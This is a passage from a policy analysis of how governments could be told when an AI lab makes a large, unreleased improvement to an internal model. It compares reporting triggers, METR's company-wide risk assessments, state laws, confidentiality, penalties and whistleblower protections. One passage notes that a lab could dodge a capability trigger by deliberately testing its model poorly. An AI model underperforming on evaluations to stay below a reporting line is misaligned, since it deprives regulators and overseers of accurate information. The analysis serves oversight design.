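Trump's June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The lab in the example isn't planning a release, so the 30-day period never begins. The framework might include other arrangements for internal models, but in early November the administration was still refusing to disclose information about it.

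The White House accord covers more of what happens inside a company. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed in September 2026 to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment. They also agreed to outside audits and reviews by an independent board committee. The White House announced no way to enforce the agreement.

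The companies later set dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their technical controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting.

If the lab in the example meets these dates, its safety team should know about the improved model from the first day of internal use. The auditor and the board committee could find out within weeks, but Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. None of the dated commitments requires anyone to tell the government or the public what the auditor or committee finds.

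Officials in California or New York would therefore probably be the first to hear about the model, at the end of April. They would get a confidential summary, which might not include a capability score. The lab wouldn't have to tell the public anything until it released the model.

### What could trigger a report

A law could instead require a report when a lab makes a large change to a model, or first uses it. The possible triggers differ in what someone has to measure and in how burdensome a false alarm is.

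| Trigger | Who measures it | Cost of a false alarm | How to protect secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute spent on the change | The lab, from job logs that an auditor can check | A short form, though routine updates could require many | Report a range instead of an exact figure |
| Gain in capability | The lab or outside testers | Repeating the tests | Report the gain without the training method |
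| First internal use | The lab, from access records | A short notice | File privately and publish after release |
| Faster research | Auditors with access to staff and internal data | Weeks or months of work | Publish only the change of pace |
| Fixed calendar | No measurement needed | A report with little new in it | Use fixed dates, which don't reveal when a jump happened |

A trigger based on compute is easy to check but hard to set. The EU's one-third test, applied to the lab itself, would miss the hypothetical improvement, which used only a tenth of the original compute. A limit of 5% would catch it. But Toolformer showed that fine-tuning can add useful abilities with 0.1% of the original compute, and a limit that low would probably catch a lot of routine work. Epoch AI points out that reasoning training gives more capability per FLOP than other kinds of post-training, so two changes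 that use the same compute can have very different effects.

A capability trigger would respond directly to the 15-point gain. Suppose a lab must report any gain of at least 5 points, and each ECI score has a standard error of 2 points. If the errors are independent, the difference between two scores has a standard error of

√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 points

An unchanged model would then set off the trigger about 4% of the time, while a true 15-point gain would almost always do so. The rule should compare each version with the last one the lab reported, not with the one immediately before it. Otherwise a lab could make four gains of 4 points each and report none of them.

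The main weakness of a capability trigger is that a lab can avoid setting it off by testing the model badly, for example with too little inference compute or without its best tools. Outside testers could repeat the tests, but they would need access to the internal model.

*Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) quotes another capability-based definition, from an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum. Under this definition, a frontier model is one that outperforms every model "widely deployed for at least 12 months". A law could use it to cover an unreleased model without counting its compute. But the definition would also cover many ordinary new models, so it is better suited to deciding who has to report than to detecting a jump.

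First internal use has a clearer date. A lab might have dozens of unfinished versions in use, so the rule would need a cutoff, such as the first day most technical staff can use a version or the first day it starts research jobs by itself. Labs seem able to supply these dates, since Anthropic told METR when each model became available to most of its employees. Under a two-week deadline, the lab in the example would have to report by 15 February, more than ten weeks before its April summary.

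An increase in research speed is closer to what regulators worry about most, but it takes longer to establish. METR's *AI Action Plan comment* asked the US government in March 2025 to measure how much leading developers had automated their research. METR's later assessment of Anthropic took about two and a half people eleven weeks, and the published evidence could still be disputed. In the example, such an assessment might not be finished until after the four months of internal use.

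If companies report on a fixed schedule, nobody has to decide whether an improvement is large enough to report. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that regular assessments of a whole company are much more promising for judging the risk from misaligned AI than assessments of one model at its public release. If a jump is equally likely on any day, regulators who receive quarterly reports would learn of it after six weeks on average and three months at most. A brief notice when a company first uses an improvement internally could shorten that delay considerably, while the quarterly report could include improvements too gradual to have a clear starting date.

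### METR's proposals and the ideas in draft laws

METR tested company-wide assessment in early 2026 for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast they were progressing. An assessment like this could have found the model in the example even though the lab had no plans to release it.

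METR prepared private reports for the companies, which could approve what non-public evidence METR disclosed, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. This protects trade secrets, but *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that evaluators such as METR have to justify in advance every piece of information they want to publish. A regulator could instead publish a fixed set of facts, withholding one only if the company explained why it had to stay private.

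METR has since published a proposal to better inform the public about the risk of losing control of AI. It has also suggested that developers share more about their training and the abilities of their models, including unreleased ones, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. The most sensitive information could go only to a government body, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary. In the example, a government office might receive the lab's test results and training figures, while the public would learn only that the lab had an internal model much better than anything it sold.

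METR recognises that reporting duties could discourage developers from looking for risks. California's rule has this problem because it requires summaries of assessments but doesn't separately require a particular test. A law could avoid it by requiring the same basic tests for every major internal model, so that a company would gain nothing by choosing not to look for risks.

The six-monthly risk reports in Anthropic's proposed framework could cover the internal model in the example, but the report might come two months after internal use ended. California's recent review recommended independent testing during development, which could happen sooner. Lawmakers would still have to decide what triggers a test and who sees the result.

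Lifland and colleagues propose going beyond reporting. Under one of their options, a company could use a model for AI research only after a waiting period, perhaps nine months from the end of its training. The lab in the example would have had to wait until long after February. But the rule would need to treat major post-training as new training, or the lab could count the waiting period from the end of the original model's training.

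### Burden, secrecy and false reports

Companies can fairly object to writing a full risk assessment every time they adjust a model. A short notice would take much less work. It could give the date of first internal use, the compute used for the change, the gain on a few standard tests, and whether the model was helping with AI research. Regulators could ask for a full assessment only when something in the notice was unusual.

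Several regulators may also want similar information. Both states let companies meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard that the state has approved. They could do the same for reporting on internal models, so that a lab files one report instead of several.

The risk of leaks to competitors is a more serious objection. Even from a test score, a rival could learn that a large gain is possible and worth trying to copy. California therefore limits access to the internal-use summaries to officials who need them and exempts the summaries from public records requests. New York is to set up a secure system for receiving them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that an earlier version of California's bill would have required companies to publish these assessments.

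Confidential filing protects companies, but it also keeps the public from hearing about a jump. From 2027, California will publish anonymised information about safety incidents and whistleblower reports each year, but the law doesn't require it to cover the internal-use summaries. The state could also report, for example, how many labs had internal models at least 10 points ahead of their public ones. But because there are only a few large labs, even an anonymous count might reveal which company had made the gain.

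Anyone who holds these reports would become a target for hackers. In 2026, according to METR's list of updates, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they didn't reach sensitive information either time, but a regulator with reports from every leading lab would be a more valuable target.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) accepts that transparency can reduce security. It recommends that labs disclose how they plan to handle dangerous abilities and internal use without revealing everything about the models.

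*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, a LessWrong post, argues that labs would spend less on improving an ability if rivals could use the resulting internal models. Each lab would have more reason to let another pay for the work, so progress would slow. Sharing models might weaken the incentive to race, but it could also help lagging labs catch up and make dangerous models easier to misuse. Telling a regulator that a model has improved carries much less of that risk than giving competitors access to it.

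The figures in a report would mostly come from the company. California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. That is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Anthropic spent about $1 million on computing every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. New York's penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

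Outside checks would probably do more than fines of this size. An auditor could compare the lab's report with its access records, repeat some of the tests and look for models missing from the report. According to another analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of California's bill would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law only requires companies to explain how they use third parties.

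Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Companies might share more with a body like this than with a regulator. But if it also collected their reports, the public would have to trust an organisation that the companies had created.

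Employees could reveal an omission that an auditor misses. California protects staff responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents when they tell the attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

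The researcher who made the 15-point improvement might not have all of these protections. Managing risk may not be part of that person's job, and the committee notes that lawmakers removed contractors from the whistleblower rules. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report violations. But keeping a much better model inside the company isn't a violation, so the law might not protect an employee who knew only about the gain and reported it. A duty to report large internal improvements would change that, because hiding one would then break the law.
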